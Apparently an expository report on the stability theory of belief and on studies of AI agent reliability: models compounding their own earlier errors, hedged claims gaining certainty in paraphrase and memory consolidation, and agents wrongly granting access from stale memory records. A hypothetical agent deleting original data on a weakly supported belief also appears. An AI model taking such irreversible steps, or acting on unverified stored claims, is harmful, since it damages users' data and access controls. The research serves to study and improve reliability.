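On the permissive side of the jump, the theory offers little safety. An agent that has copied 68 tables and believes that all the copies are sound can, by closure, use this belief as a premise for deleting the originals, even with a 49.5 per cent chance that at least one copy is bad. Raising r would prevent this. "All steps are correct" allows only one pattern of correct and incorrect steps, so it is stable whenever its probability is above r. The longest plans that pass are as follows.

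| Each step correct with probability | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 13 steps | 5 steps | 2 steps |
| 0.99 | 68 steps | 28 steps | 10 steps |
| 0.999 | 692 steps | 287 steps | 105 steps |

These limits apply when errors are independent. If all the copies depend on a single script, as in the earlier example, the probability that "all the copies are sound" stays at 0.99 however many tables the agent copies, and the claim is stable at every r shown here.

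The agent's strongest belief also depends on how it divides the possibilities. With 69 steps and r = 1/2, three questions about the same plan lead to three different strongest beliefs.

| Question | Strongest stable answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Which steps are wrong? | At least two steps are correct | almost 1 |
| How many steps are wrong? | At most one | 0.85 |
| Is any step wrong? | Yes | 0.5002 |

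The second belief could be useful to an agent whose plan can survive one mistake. But if the agent combined the second answer with the third, it would conclude that exactly one step is wrong, which has a probability of 0.35. Closure holds only among answers to the same question, so it doesn't justify combining answers to different ones. An agent that writes its conclusions into a shared file without recording which question each one answered can't tell from the file which conclusions it may combine.

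### How much a stable reasoner can believe

Several philosophers object that the theory permits too little belief. In *Belief Revision from Probability*, Goodman and Salow (2023) consider someone who will flip a coin until it lands heads. Whatever the coin's bias, the only informative belief that stability allows about the number of flips is that there will be exactly one. At r = 1/2, for example, "heads will come by flip n" is stable only if the first heads is more likely to come exactly on flip n than later. That requires a coin that favours heads, and with such a coin "heads on the first flip" is already stable. An agent that keeps calling a server that answers half the time could not believe that the server will answer within 20 calls, although the probability is 0.999999.

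Goodman and Salow also reject the idea behind the theory. They think a reasoner may lose a belief after learning something consistent with everything they believed. With a standard of 0.99, it is reasonable to believe before the first flip of a fair coin that heads will come by the seventh flip. If the first flip lands tails, the reasonable belief becomes that heads will come by the eighth, so the reasoner drops the earlier belief without having made a mistake.

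Hans Rott made the complaint more generally in *Stability and Scepticism in the Modelling of Doxastic States* (2017), arguing that Leitgeb's theory may be too sceptical for real life. In *From Probabilities to Categorical Beliefs*, Douven and Rott then measured how sceptical it is. They drew up to ten million random probability distributions over as many as 1,000 possibilities and counted how often each rule produced at least one belief that was not already certain. At a threshold of 0.9, the stability rule produced such a belief for 18 per cent of the distributions over three possibilities and about 12 per cent of those over 1,000. The Lockean thesis and a rule by Hanti Lin and Kevin Kelly almost always produced one when there were 20 or more possibilities.

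In about 95 per cent of the successes at that threshold, the reasoner could exclude only the least probable possibility. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 raised the success rate to about 72 per cent. These figures apply less to an agent that has just read an error log, because a log, unlike a random draw, tends to concentrate probability on a few causes. They do fit the 69-step plan, where probability is spread thinly over a vast number of patterns.

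Flaminio and colleagues reach a matching limit starting from Lockean belief sets. Their condition for such a set to be closed under deduction is the stability test for r = 1/2. It follows that if the strongest belief leaves n possibilities open, its probability must be greater than n/(n + 1). This is because each of the n possibilities must be more probable than everything the belief rules out, so the total probability of what it rules out is less than 1/(n + 1). "File or script" leaves two possibilities open, so it needs a probability above 2/3, and it has 0.85. A belief that leaves ten yes-or-no claims open allows 1,024 combinations and needs a probability above 0.999. To keep its beliefs closed under deduction, an agent therefore has to settle most of its questions or be almost certain of what it does believe.

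### Two rules that compete with stability

Goodman and Salow's own rule goes through the possibilities from most to least probable. It leaves each one open unless the more probable ones already have a total probability of at least t, a chosen threshold. The reasoner believes that the truth is among the open possibilities, and this belief always has a probability of at least t. Statisticians build the most compact intervals for an unknown quantity in much the same way.

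Lin and Kelly's rule compares each possibility only with the most probable one and discards it if it is less than a fixed fraction as probable. Both rules preserve conjunction closure because each produces a strongest belief. The next table uses t = 0.55 for Goodman and Salow and a fraction of one half for Lin and Kelly, so that all the rules start from the same belief about the sales report.

| Rule | Four causes | Damage split in two | 69 steps, by pattern |
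|---|---|---|---|
| Stability, r = 1/2 | File | File or script | At least two correct |
| Goodman and Salow | File | File | At most one wrong |
| Lin and Kelly | File | File or script | All correct |

Goodman and Salow's rule keeps the belief in a damaged file after the split because both kinds of damage still rank above the script. But if damage were split into three kinds with a probability of 0.20 each, the script would rank first, and the agent would believe only "file or script". On the 69-step plan, the rule does much better than stability. Even with t raised to 0.95, it lets the agent believe that at most two steps are wrong, which has a probability of 0.97.

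Lin and Kelly's rule is dangerous for long plans. A pattern with one mistake is 99 times less probable than the pattern with none, so the rule discards it, along with every pattern with more mistakes. The agent therefore believes that all the steps are correct, however many there are. For a plan of 1,000 steps, the probability that this belief is true is about 0.00004. The agent with the hundred copied tables would believe that it can safely delete the old database, when the probability of that is 0.37.

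Goodman and Salow make this objection with a deck of cards. The deck is probably an ordinary one, but there is a 0.1 chance that it consists of 52 aces of spades. If the reasoner asks which deck it is and which card will come up, each card from the ordinary deck has a probability of about 0.017. The trick deck is then by far the most probable answer, so the reasoner believes the deck is the trick one, even though the probability of that is only 0.1. Asking a coarser question avoids the worst of this problem, but loses some of the orderly behaviour that makes Lin and Kelly's rule attractive.

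If evidence only rules out possibilities and leaves the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged, a reasoner who follows Lin and Kelly never forms new beliefs on learning something they already believed. Goodman and Salow's rule lacks this property. In the coin example with a standard of 0.99, the reasoner believes that heads will come within seven flips. If a witness then confirms that it did, the reasoner may come to believe that it came within six.

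This is sensible when there is a witness. But an agent that treats its own earlier conclusion as evidence would take the same step without learning anything new, and would then believe something with a probability of 0.984, which is below its own standard. A designer who adopts Goodman and Salow's rule has to keep the agent's beliefs separate from its evidence, much as Kyburg separated his two bodies of accepted statements.

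In *Pluralism about belief states*, a reply to Leitgeb, Richard Pettigrew suggests that there may be several kinds of categorical state, each with some of the roles and norms that Leitgeb assigns to belief. An agent could then have one mark for claims it can use to choose what to try next and another for claims it can rely on for an irreversible step.

### Revising what was settled

An agent can update its beliefs in two ways when it reads a new result. It can go back to its probabilities, condition them on the result and apply its rule for belief again. Or it can revise its list of beliefs directly, which would be convenient if the probabilities were no longer in its context. Kelly and Lin asked when the two procedures agree, and proved that under plausible assumptions the standard theory of belief revision cannot guarantee agreement. (That theory is known as AGM, after Carlos Alchourrón,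 Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson.)

Mierzewski studied the revisions that result from conditioning the probabilities and then applying the stability rule. These revisions agree with the probabilities by construction, so the open question was whether one could describe them without mentioning probabilities. Mierzewski proved a theorem that states exactly which patterns of revision can arise this way. Its conditions are intricate, and Mierzewski notes that they can be seen as implicitly encoding some of the probabilities. No simple ranking of possibilities by plausibility can reproduce the revisions. An agent that saved only its settled beliefs, or even a ranked list of causes, would in general have too little information to revise its beliefs correctly.

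Stable revision also supports only very weak forms of reasoning by cases. Suppose one of two equally probable servers handled the import, and the file has a 0.60 probability of being damaged whichever server it was. If the agent learned which server handled the import, it would believe that the file is damaged, since 0.60 exceeds 0.40. Until then, it does not believe this, because damage is split into two possibilities with probability 0.30 each, and neither exceeds the 0.40 probability that the file is sound. The agent therefore has to look up the server before it can conclude that the file is damaged, though most people would say the lookup is unnecessary because either answer leads to the same conclusion.

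Flaminio and colleagues propose a different repair for belief sets that are not closed, which is to change the probabilities. Their method is related to Richard Jeffrey's rule for uncertain evidence. They aim to alter as few beliefs as possible while accommodating a new claim, and they state when revising by a suitable claim makes the whole set closed. An agent that did this without new evidence would make its beliefs closed by becoming more confident than its evidence warrants.

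### Measuring stability inside language models

Leitgeb's property is all or nothing. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, turned it into a score and estimated it for 12 models. For a claim P that the model believes, the score is

γ(P) = (number of other claims x, not disbelieved, with P(P | x) > t) / (number of other claims not disbelieved),

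where t is the model's threshold for belief. A score of 0.8 means that P stays above the threshold given four in five of the other claims that the model does not reject.

None of these quantities can be observed directly, so Dies and colleagues estimated them with probes. A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input, here those produced as the model processes a statement. They trained theirs on labelled statements to give the probabilities that a statement is true, false or neither. The statements were about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. Those labelled "neither" were about invented things, such as a city called Norminsk. They counted a new statement as a belief of the model if "true" was its most probable class, and as a claim the model left open if "neither" was. They set t to the lowest probability of "true"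 among the beliefs, which can be as low as about one third because there are three classes.

The conditional probabilities came from a second probe, trained on sentences of the form "Given x, P" that the models had processed. For training, each sentence got the same label as P if x was true or was neither true nor false, and was labeled neither true nor false if x was false.

A claim's probability explained less than half of the variation in its stability. When Dies and colleagues fitted a flexible curve from probability to stability and tested it on held-out claims, it accounted for a median of 46 per cent of the variation for cities, 39 per cent for medicines and 47 per cent for words. Some of the remaining variation must be measurement noise, but probably not all of it, because the same claims tended to be unexpectedly fragile in different models. The remaining variation was positively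 correlated in 99 per cent of comparisons between two models, with median correlations between 0.23 and 0.31. Dies and colleagues acknowledge that using the same statements and probing method across models could also produce this agreement.

They then tested whether the score predicts behaviour. They paired beliefs that had nearly the same probability but different stability, and asked the model whether each statement was true or false. They objected to each answer three times, mildly and without giving an argument, for instance "I'm not convinced. Can you think it over one more time?" After each objection, they recorded how far the probability of the model's first answer had moved in either direction.

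The less stable beliefs moved more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and domain, compared with about 18 expected if stability made no difference. The evidence is weaker than that contrast suggests because the 36 results share statements and come from only four families of models. The differences were also small, with medians of 0.011, 0.026 and 0.022 in the three domains on a scale from 0 to 1. The 95 per cent confidence interval included zero in 24 of the 36 cases, was entirely in the expected direction in 11, and was entirely in the opposite direction in one.

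Repeatedly asking "are you sure?" is also a poor substitute for presenting evidence. According to Wu, a reversed answer can count against a model's beliefs being stable in Leitgeb's sense only if the challenge is evidence compatible with everything the model believes, the model revises by conditioning, and its answers report its beliefs faithfully. Experiments in which a user merely objects do not establish any of these conditions.

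The 12 models have between 3 billion and 72 billion parameters, and the newest came out in March 2025, so the results may not carry over to the much stronger models now used as agents. When Dies and colleagues estimated the conditional probabilities another way, the scores bunched near 1, although the two methods ranked claims similarly. At most 0.21 per cent of the pairs they measured satisfied the relevant laws of probability exactly, though the typical correction was only 1.5 to 6.2 percentage points.

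The claims were simple facts, and most have no bearing on one another. Learning where one city lies should not change the probability that Surat is in India. A coherent reasoner would therefore score close to 1 on nearly all such claims, but the typical model averaged 0.88 for cities and 0.71 for medicines. The score may partly measure how easily an irrelevant sentence disturbs a model's internal state. That would be useful to know about an agent with a long context, but it is a different weakness from believing something that relevant evidence could overturn.

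The score also conditions on only one claim at a time, whereas Leitgeb's definition covers every combination of claims. In the 69-step plan, the probability that step 7 is correct remains 0.99 given that any other single step is correct. With any threshold below 0.99, each of the 69 conclusions would get a perfect score of 1, though the stability theory does not let the agent believe any of them.

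## Models that read their own earlier errors

A false conclusion in an agent's context misleads the later steps that rely on it. Experiments on language models suggest that reading many of its own errors also makes a model more likely to err in work that does not depend on them.

An early sign came from Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions that are hard to answer without working, such as whether a number is prime. Both models nearly always began with "yes" or "no" and then justified it. GPT-4, for example, answered that 9,677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, which is actually 9,685. When Zhang and colleagues asked about such false claims in a new session, ChatGPT rejected 67 per cent of its own and GPT-4 rejected 87 per cent. They called the pattern hallucination snowballing: after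 a wrong answer, the model adds false claims to support it, including claims it can recognise as false when they stand alone. (For the prime numbers, the right reply to every check was "no", so a model inclined to say "no" would also have scored well.)

In these answers, each new false claim supported the first one. A task must score each step separately to show whether errors also cause mistakes in steps that do not depend on them.

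### A running total with the plan supplied

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, designed such a task. The model receives a dictionary that gives each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. It then gets one word per turn and must reply with only the running total. If the first three words are "alarm" (88), "coach" (−31) and "doubt" (−64), the correct replies are 88, 57 and −7.

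The words serve as the plan by telling the model what to look up next, and the dictionary contains all the knowledge it needs. Sinha and colleagues supplied both because researchers disagreed about why models fail at long but simple tasks. They suspected that models make mistakes while carrying out a plan they already have, whereas others saw an inability to reason. When they tested looking up a number and adding two numbers separately, the models' accuracy was nearly perfect over long sessions. The models struggle when they have to do both while keeping the total up to date.

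They scored the replies in two ways. Task accuracy is the share of attempts that contain no mistake so far. Turn accuracy counts an update as correct if the model added the right number to its own previous total, whether or not that total was right. Suppose the model replies 58 instead of 57 after "coach", and then −6 after "doubt". The second total is wrong, but the update is correct because 58 − 64 = −6. A model that accepted the 58 and went on adding correctly would get every later total wrong by one, but its turn accuracy would not fall.

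The main tests used two families of open models, Qwen3 and Gemma3, with between 4 billion and 32 billion parameters. All but the smallest model in each family almost always got the first turn right. But by turn 15, the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its attempts. A model with a constant accuracy of 0.99 per turn would take 69 turns to reach that failure rate. Turn accuracy also fell as the sessions went on, so a small, constant error rate does not fully explain the mistakes.

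### Errors placed in the history

Later turns have longer contexts, which also contain more errors. To separate the effects of length and errors, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with invented ones in the same format and chose what share would be wrong. They then measured turn accuracy at a fixed point, such as turn 100, so the context was equally long whatever the share of errors.

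Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even when the history contained no errors, so length alone lowers accuracy. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong replies in the history rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning.

Greater model size largely solved the problem of length but did not solve self-conditioning. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and a Qwen3 model, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 when all the earlier replies were correct, but their accuracy still declined as the share of errors in those replies increased.

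Self-conditioning reduces the chance of success in runs that could have survived a mistake. It cannot lower the chance of a flawless run, because the model has no errors to read until it makes one. Suppose an agent has a 0.01 chance of a mistake at each step until its first mistake, and a 0.05 chance at each step afterward. Over 100 steps, the chance of no mistakes is 0.37, the same as if the chance per step had stayed at 0.01. But the expected number of mistakes rises from 1 to about 2.5, and the chance of making at most one falls from 0.74 to 0.46.

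Sinha and colleagues tried two remedies. Telling models to recheck the previous total before each update helped the Gemma3 models at first, but the extra text filled their contexts sooner, and accuracy then collapsed. Showing the model only the most recent turns worked better. This suits a running total, because the model needs only its last reply, but an agent may need a result from 60 steps earlier.

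The effect is harder to isolate in ordinary agent runs. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that roughly 20, 33 and 48 per cent of the failures resembled self-conditioning. They looked for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes, but an agent can also do that because it still lacks the information it needs.

### Models that reason before answering

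The models in these tests had to reply with a number straight away. Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem in writing first. With this mode switched on, the Qwen3 models' accuracy at turn 100 no longer depended on the share of errors in their earlier replies, and stayed about the same even when every earlier reply was wrong.

Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning rewards these models for solving the task, which may weaken their tendency to continue a text in the most likely way. The test also removed the written reasoning from earlier turns, so the model approached each turn more independently. When they inspected the reasoning, they found it did not refer back to earlier replies. All the words were still in the context, so a model could work out the total without relying on its previous answers. An agent investigating a faulty sales report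 can't go back to the original evidence in this way once a summary has replaced the log.

Asking an ordinary model to reason step by step did not have the same effect. Gemma3 models still did worse when the history contained more errors. Sinha and colleagues had to generate the earlier reasoning with a program, though, which may have affected the result.

Reasoning also greatly increased how many steps a model could carry out in a single reply. Sinha and colleagues tested this by giving each model many words at once and finding the longest list it could add up with at least 80 per cent accuracy. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 could handle no more than six words. Among the reasoning models, GPT-5 reached 2,176 words, Claude Sonnet 4 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. The models had no earlier replies to read in this test, so the figures measure how far the best models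 of 2025 could carry out a given plan, but not how they would have reacted to a history of errors.

### Trust or imitation

A false total in the context could cause further errors in two ways. The model might build on it as if it were correct. Or the model might treat the whole record as a pattern to continue, in which case a record with many wrong sums would make another more likely.

If a model's only fault were trusting an earlier wrong total, its later totals would be wrong but its updates would still be correct. Serval (2026) observed this in an easier task in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched off, processed a series of records and numbered each one. At around step 100, Serval replaced the number in the model's last reply with one that was ten too high. In all 20 runs, the count was still ten too high 16 to 20 steps later, so the model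 had accepted the false number and kept adding one correctly. When Serval put the true count before every later message, all 20 runs returned to it within two steps.

In Sinha and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the updates themselves got worse. Trusting a false total does not explain this decline, because adding −64 to 58 is no harder than adding it to 57. Making more errors is also not a reasonable response to evidence of one's own unreliability, since a bookkeeper who finds that half of yesterday's entries are wrong has a reason to check today's more carefully.

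Imitation explains why a model's earlier errors lead to more errors. A language model learns mainly by predicting how texts continue, and the same ability lets it pick up a task from a few examples in its instructions. Sinha and colleagues propose that a model's wrong replies also act as examples. The benefit of hiding older turns fits this account, because it removes most of the error-prone record but leaves the last total visible, and a model that accepted earlier results as settled would still use that total. The shorter context also helps for other reasons. Serval's result is compatible with imitation too, because the model's context contained one odd jump among a hundred correct steps, and the model continued the usual pattern of adding one.

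A more direct way to separate the explanations is to tell the model that the earlier text is wrong. The model should then stop trusting the text but could still imitate it. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models problems together with one or two failed solutions and told them to check these before writing their own. On competition mathematics, most of the open models scored 10 to 20 percentage points lower than they did without a failed solution. Even when the models were told that the solution was wrong and warned not to copy it, accuracy on most of the benchmarks remained well below the level reached without a failed solution.

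Cheng and colleagues also compared the structure of models' attempts at the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Models that saw a failed attempt produced new attempts more similar to it than those made without seeing it, even when they were told it had failed. If the models had merely treated the failed attempt as unreliable, their new attempts should have been less similar to it.

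The results varied greatly between models. On ten problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, GPT-OSS-20B's score dropped from 52 to 18 per cent with one failed solution in its context, while GPT-5's stayed at about 88 per cent. Across the four sets of competition problems, GPT-5 lost at most about 6 points and Gemini 3 Pro at most about 4. Some of the open models recovered fully when they had themselves judged the solution to be wrong, but GPT-OSS-20B did not. The failed solutions for each task came from a pool of three strong open models, so this experiment concerns errors in the context generally, not only a model's own.

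Models in two studies also tended to correct an error less often when it was presented as their own text than when it was presented as someone else's. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed identical errors either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, which the model then continued. For 14 open models without reasoning, accuracy was on average 64.5 per cent lower, in relative terms, when the error was in the model's reply. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) kept a model's false claim word for word but relabelled it as coming from an outside source, such as a memory store or a user. The rate of explicit corrections rose by 23 to 93 percentage points, and the increase was significant in 10 of 12 settings.

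Another of Tsui's results suggests that this comes from imitating training text rather than from misplaced trust in the model's own work. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed 89 per cent of the gap. The word contains no evidence of a mistake, so a model that trusted its earlier work would have little reason to revise it, but the word does change what kind of text is likely to come next. Tsui also counted words such as "wait" and "however" in training data. The typical example had none in the data for models without reasoning, and 30 or 170 in two large collections of reasoning data, depending on the collection.

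### Tests on models released in 2026

In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) gave 43 problems about shapes to Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They showed each model a wrong answer as its own earlier reply, then asked the question again. Accuracy fell by 37 per cent on average. In three small open models, the loss grew almost steadily as the number of earlier wrong replies rose from one to five.

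When seven small open models got difficult four-option science questions wrong, they mostly chose the wrong option they had already seen. After five earlier replies, this accounted for 65 to 94 per cent of their errors, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong options at random. But since the earlier replies answered the same question, trust and imitation both predict that the model will repeat them. The running total separates the two better because every turn brings a new word.

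Newer models also act on false records. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) stopped agents after they had changed a database entry. The researchers then independently varied whether the change was really in the database and whether the agent's history contained a success or failure message. GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 took over and tried to finish the task.

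| | Message of failure | Message of success |
|---|---|---|
| Change missing from the database | 45% | 28% |
| Change present in the database | 38% | 49% |

The figures are the share of tasks completed, which a false message lowered in both rows of the table. When a change had taken effect but the message reported failure, Claude Sonnet 5 often made the change again. In tasks where the change added a row to the database, it added the row again in 51 per cent of attempts, compared with 4 per cent after a true message of success. Imitating the style of its record would not by itself explain this. However, the messages came from software, not the model, and the failure message was more explicit because it stated that no data had changed.

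In another experiment, Pakhomov and colleagues used 319 runs in which an agent had entered a wrong value in a grid. With the history unchanged, the new model got 50 per cent of the next few unfinished squares right. This rose to 66 per cent when they added a note that pointed out the error and gave the correct value, and fell to 44 per cent when they instead rewrote the history so that the agent appeared to have entered the correct value, while the grid still held the wrong one.

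Removing a visible error should have helped if such errors were the main problem. Trust predicts some of the loss, because a model that reads that a square is correctly filled has no reason to return to it. But most of the loss fell on other squares, and Pakhomov and colleagues have no explanation for that. Removing a single error is also a weak test of imitation. Neither Pakhomov and colleagues nor Nam and colleagues varied the share of errors across a long series of separate updates, so their results do not show whether the models of 2026 still self-condition in Sinha and colleagues' sense.

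### Confidence before the reasoning is finished

Written reasoning can protect a model from its earlier errors only if the reasoning determines the answer. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, examined how early a model settles on its answer. They cut each piece of reasoning at 11 points, from the beginning to the end, and made the model answer immediately several times at each point. They measured the model's confidence at each point as the share of these answers that matched its eventual answer.

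If confidence rose fairly steadily, they classed the reasoning as progressive. If it showed little upward trend, usually because it was high from the start, they classed it as prematurely confident. The cut-off was a rank correlation of 0.4 between confidence and position in the text. Another model, o3-mini, then counted logical flaws, such as unsupported claims and contradictions. The table gives the average number of flaws per answer for two models with 32 billion parameters.

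| Benchmark | Prematurely confident | Progressive |
|---|---|---|
| CSQA, everyday knowledge | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 2.78 | 2.50 |
| LSAT, legal reasoning | 5.84 | 4.36 |
| MuSR, multi-step reasoning | 1.14 | 1.05 |

The difference is large for everyday knowledge and small for science and multi-step reasoning. Wrong answers do not fully explain it. With a cut-off of 0.5, 12.5 per cent of the prematurely confident correct answers to everyday questions contained a flaw, compared with 3.7 per cent of the other correct answers. The measure tracks the trend in confidence, not its level, so it can also count erratic reasoning as premature. A second measure, which penalised early confidence directly, classified more than 87 per cent of the answers the same way.

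A model may be confident from the start because it knows the answer, so early confidence is not a fault in itself. This could also be why Gai and colleagues found more premature confidence in larger models when they compared Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. But the steps the model then writes look like reasons for its conclusion, even though the conclusion does not depend on them. An agent that saves both the steps and the conclusion would have a poor basis for deciding later how much to rely on the conclusion.

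A training experiment gives better evidence that early commitment causes errors. Gai and colleagues trained a small model on hard arithmetic puzzles, rewarding it when the chance of a correct answer grew gradually as it reasoned. Accuracy reached 61 per cent, compared with 19 per cent after ordinary reinforcement learning. Some of that gain came from giving wrong attempts credit for partial progress. When the new reward applied only to correct attempts, so that it could only discourage early commitment, accuracy still improved by 24 percentage points.

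Longer reasoning does not reliably undo an early mistake. *FoE* (2026), a study of how errors spread within long reasoning, found that models removed very few of their own errors by reflecting on them. Models often write several solutions before they answer, and one 8-billion-parameter Qwen model reflected 62.5 per cent less often in its last solution than in its first.

Inserting doubt into a model's reasoning can help when the model fails to catch its own errors. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026), four small open models rarely noticed errors while reasoning, and they solved fewer than 40 per cent of the problems even after being shown where the error was. But they became measurably more likely to abandon a wrong line of reasoning when the experimenters inserted expressions of uncertainty into it.

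## How a hedged remark becomes a stored fact

Suppose a manager tells the retailer's agent, "I think the Leeds shop may have switched to the new tills." The new tills write sales files in a different format. The agent notes that Leeds has apparently switched, and a memory system condenses the note to "Leeds uses the new tills". Three weeks later, another run retrieves that sentence, reads the Leeds file as if it were in the new format, and gets the totals wrong.

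The manager's remark was reasonable, and every rewrite kept its subject. But the rewriting dropped who made the claim, how sure they were and when it applied. The claim could lose these details at any handoff, where one step passes a result to a later step, a memory store or another agent. Hedges, which mark a claim as uncertain, are often dropped first, like "I think" and "may" in the manager's remark.

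### Rewording changes how certain a claim sounds

A model can change a claim's certainty even when it only has to reword a sentence. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five models to paraphrase 397 sentences about scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. One report offered chronic lung disease as a possible explanation for a feature of the scan, but Qwen3-8B's paraphrase gave it as the explanation.

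Belem and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 mini each original and its rewrite as "Text A" and "Text B", and asked it to judge on a five-point scale which text expressed the main finding with more certainty. The model judged every pair twice, once in each order. If it favored a different text each time, they counted the pair as a tie.

They checked this judge against 129 people, using 240 of the pairs. The people agreed only weakly with one another, at about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model's verdicts correlated at 0.47 with the average human judgment, compared with 0.34 for a typical participant's. The model is therefore a fair substitute for an average reader, but its verdict on any single sentence is weak evidence.

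The table gives the percentage of rewrites that sounded more certain or less certain than the original.

| Model | Science, paraphrased | Science, as news | Medicine, paraphrased | Medicine, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 |
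| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 |

Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. On the scientific sentences, GPT-5.4 nano and Llama raised and lowered it about equally often. On the medical sentences, GPT-5.4 nano raised it three times as often as it lowered it, while Llama lowered it more often than it raised it.

An agent's doubtful conclusions are the most likely to gain certainty. Four of the five models raised the certainty of 50 to 75 per cent of the least certain scientific sentences, and most models lowered it for a smaller share of the most certain ones. Hedged sentences have more room to gain certainty than to lose it, but that can't explain the whole imbalance, because confident sentences have more room to lose it and the two groups were the same size.

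Larger models did better in some cases. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 56 per cent of the news rewrites, compared with 75 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5, but GPT-5.4 did no better than GPT-5.4 nano. When Belem and colleagues told the models to preserve meaning, add nothing and keep the original certainty, the average rate for news rewrites fell from 64 to 42 per cent, and increases and decreases in certainty became about equally common. That balance removes most of the bias from a large collection of notes, but an agent that relies on a single note still has a good chance of reading an altered one.

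### Five rewrites in a row

Agents often rewrite their own notes more than once. When a long run fills the context, coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code replace the history with a summary, then build each later summary on the previous one. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that repeated summarizing can only discard more information. The agent must also write each summary before it knows what later steps will need. A hedge about the Leeds tills looks unnecessary until a later step has to choose a file format.

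Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase its own output five times and compared every version with the original. In the medical data, Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the certainty of 20 per cent of the sentences after one rewrite and 40 per cent after five. Across the models, the share of sentences with raised certainty grew by 13 to 20 percentage points between the first rewrite and the fifth, while the share with lowered certainty hardly changed.

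If each rewrite had an independent 20 per cent chance of inflating a sentence that was still intact, and nothing reversed the change, the share after five would be

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67.

The actual rise was much slower. Perhaps some sentences are far more vulnerable than others, or later rewrites undo some of the damage.

In the scientific sentences, nearly all of the change came with the first rewrite, and the rates then levelled off instead of building up as they did in the medical sentences. The medical sentences contained about three times as many markers of uncertainty per 100 words, so they had more of them to lose in later rounds, but Belem and colleagues did not establish that this caused the difference.

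### A true remark that goes out of date

A memory record, unlike a paraphrase, usually has to be shorter than the original. Products such as mem0 and LangMem use a language model to extract brief, standalone facts from a conversation. Developers call this consolidation. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) tested what happens when an agent acts on such facts.

The agent decided whether a fictional employee, Alice, could use various resources. It could grant a request, deny it or escalate it to someone else. In the simplest case, nobody tried to deceive the agent. Someone correctly mentioned in passing that Alice had become an administrator. She later lost the role, but the change never reached the memory system.

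Mem0 and LangMem both stored Alice's promotion as a plain fact in all four test conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then wrongly granted 11 of 16 requests with mem0's record and 12 of 16 with LangMem's. When the same conversation also included a statement that Alice had lost the role, both products updated their records and the agent made no wrong grants. Consolidation can therefore handle a correction that appears in the conversation, but without one, the agent needs some sign that the record may be old.

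The example record from mem0 dated the promotion to around 19 June 2026, which an agent could have compared with the current date. LangMem's example record said "last week", which becomes false as the record ages. *Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts* (2026) examines a subtler cue, where only the verb form marks a fact as temporary, as in "I'm staying in Leeds".

Kwon describes the remarks about Alice as hedged, but the five casual wordings listed for a related test contain no "probably" or "I think". In those examples, the record mainly loses the fact that someone made the remark in passing. A small test of Zep, another memory product, is more informative about hedges. For 12 fictional people, Zep never turned "probably an admin" into a flat fact, but it did so with "rumor has it" in 11 cases. When a claim was attributed to a named source, Zep dropped the name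 in all 12 cases, although it also kept the original message.

In a later study, *FACTWASH*, Kwon (2026) ran an automatic checker on eight hedged, second-hand claims that mem0 had stored, and the checker flagged five. About one in four of its flags on real output is a false alarm, so the count is rough. Among the faulty records, lost standing accounted for 55 per cent of those made from conversational hearsay, but only 7 per cent of those made from business email. An ordinary test of factual accuracy would miss this kind of fault because the record still contains the claim.

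### The wordings that agents act on

Even if a hedge survives storage, the agent that retrieves it still has to take it into account. In the next test, Kwon put the false claim that Alice is an administrator directly into the agent's instructions, in several wordings. The table gives the share of requests each model wrongly granted.

| Wording | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
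|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat statement | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| "a user states" | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| "reportedly" | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| "probably" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| "rumor has it" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| "recorded but never verified" | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

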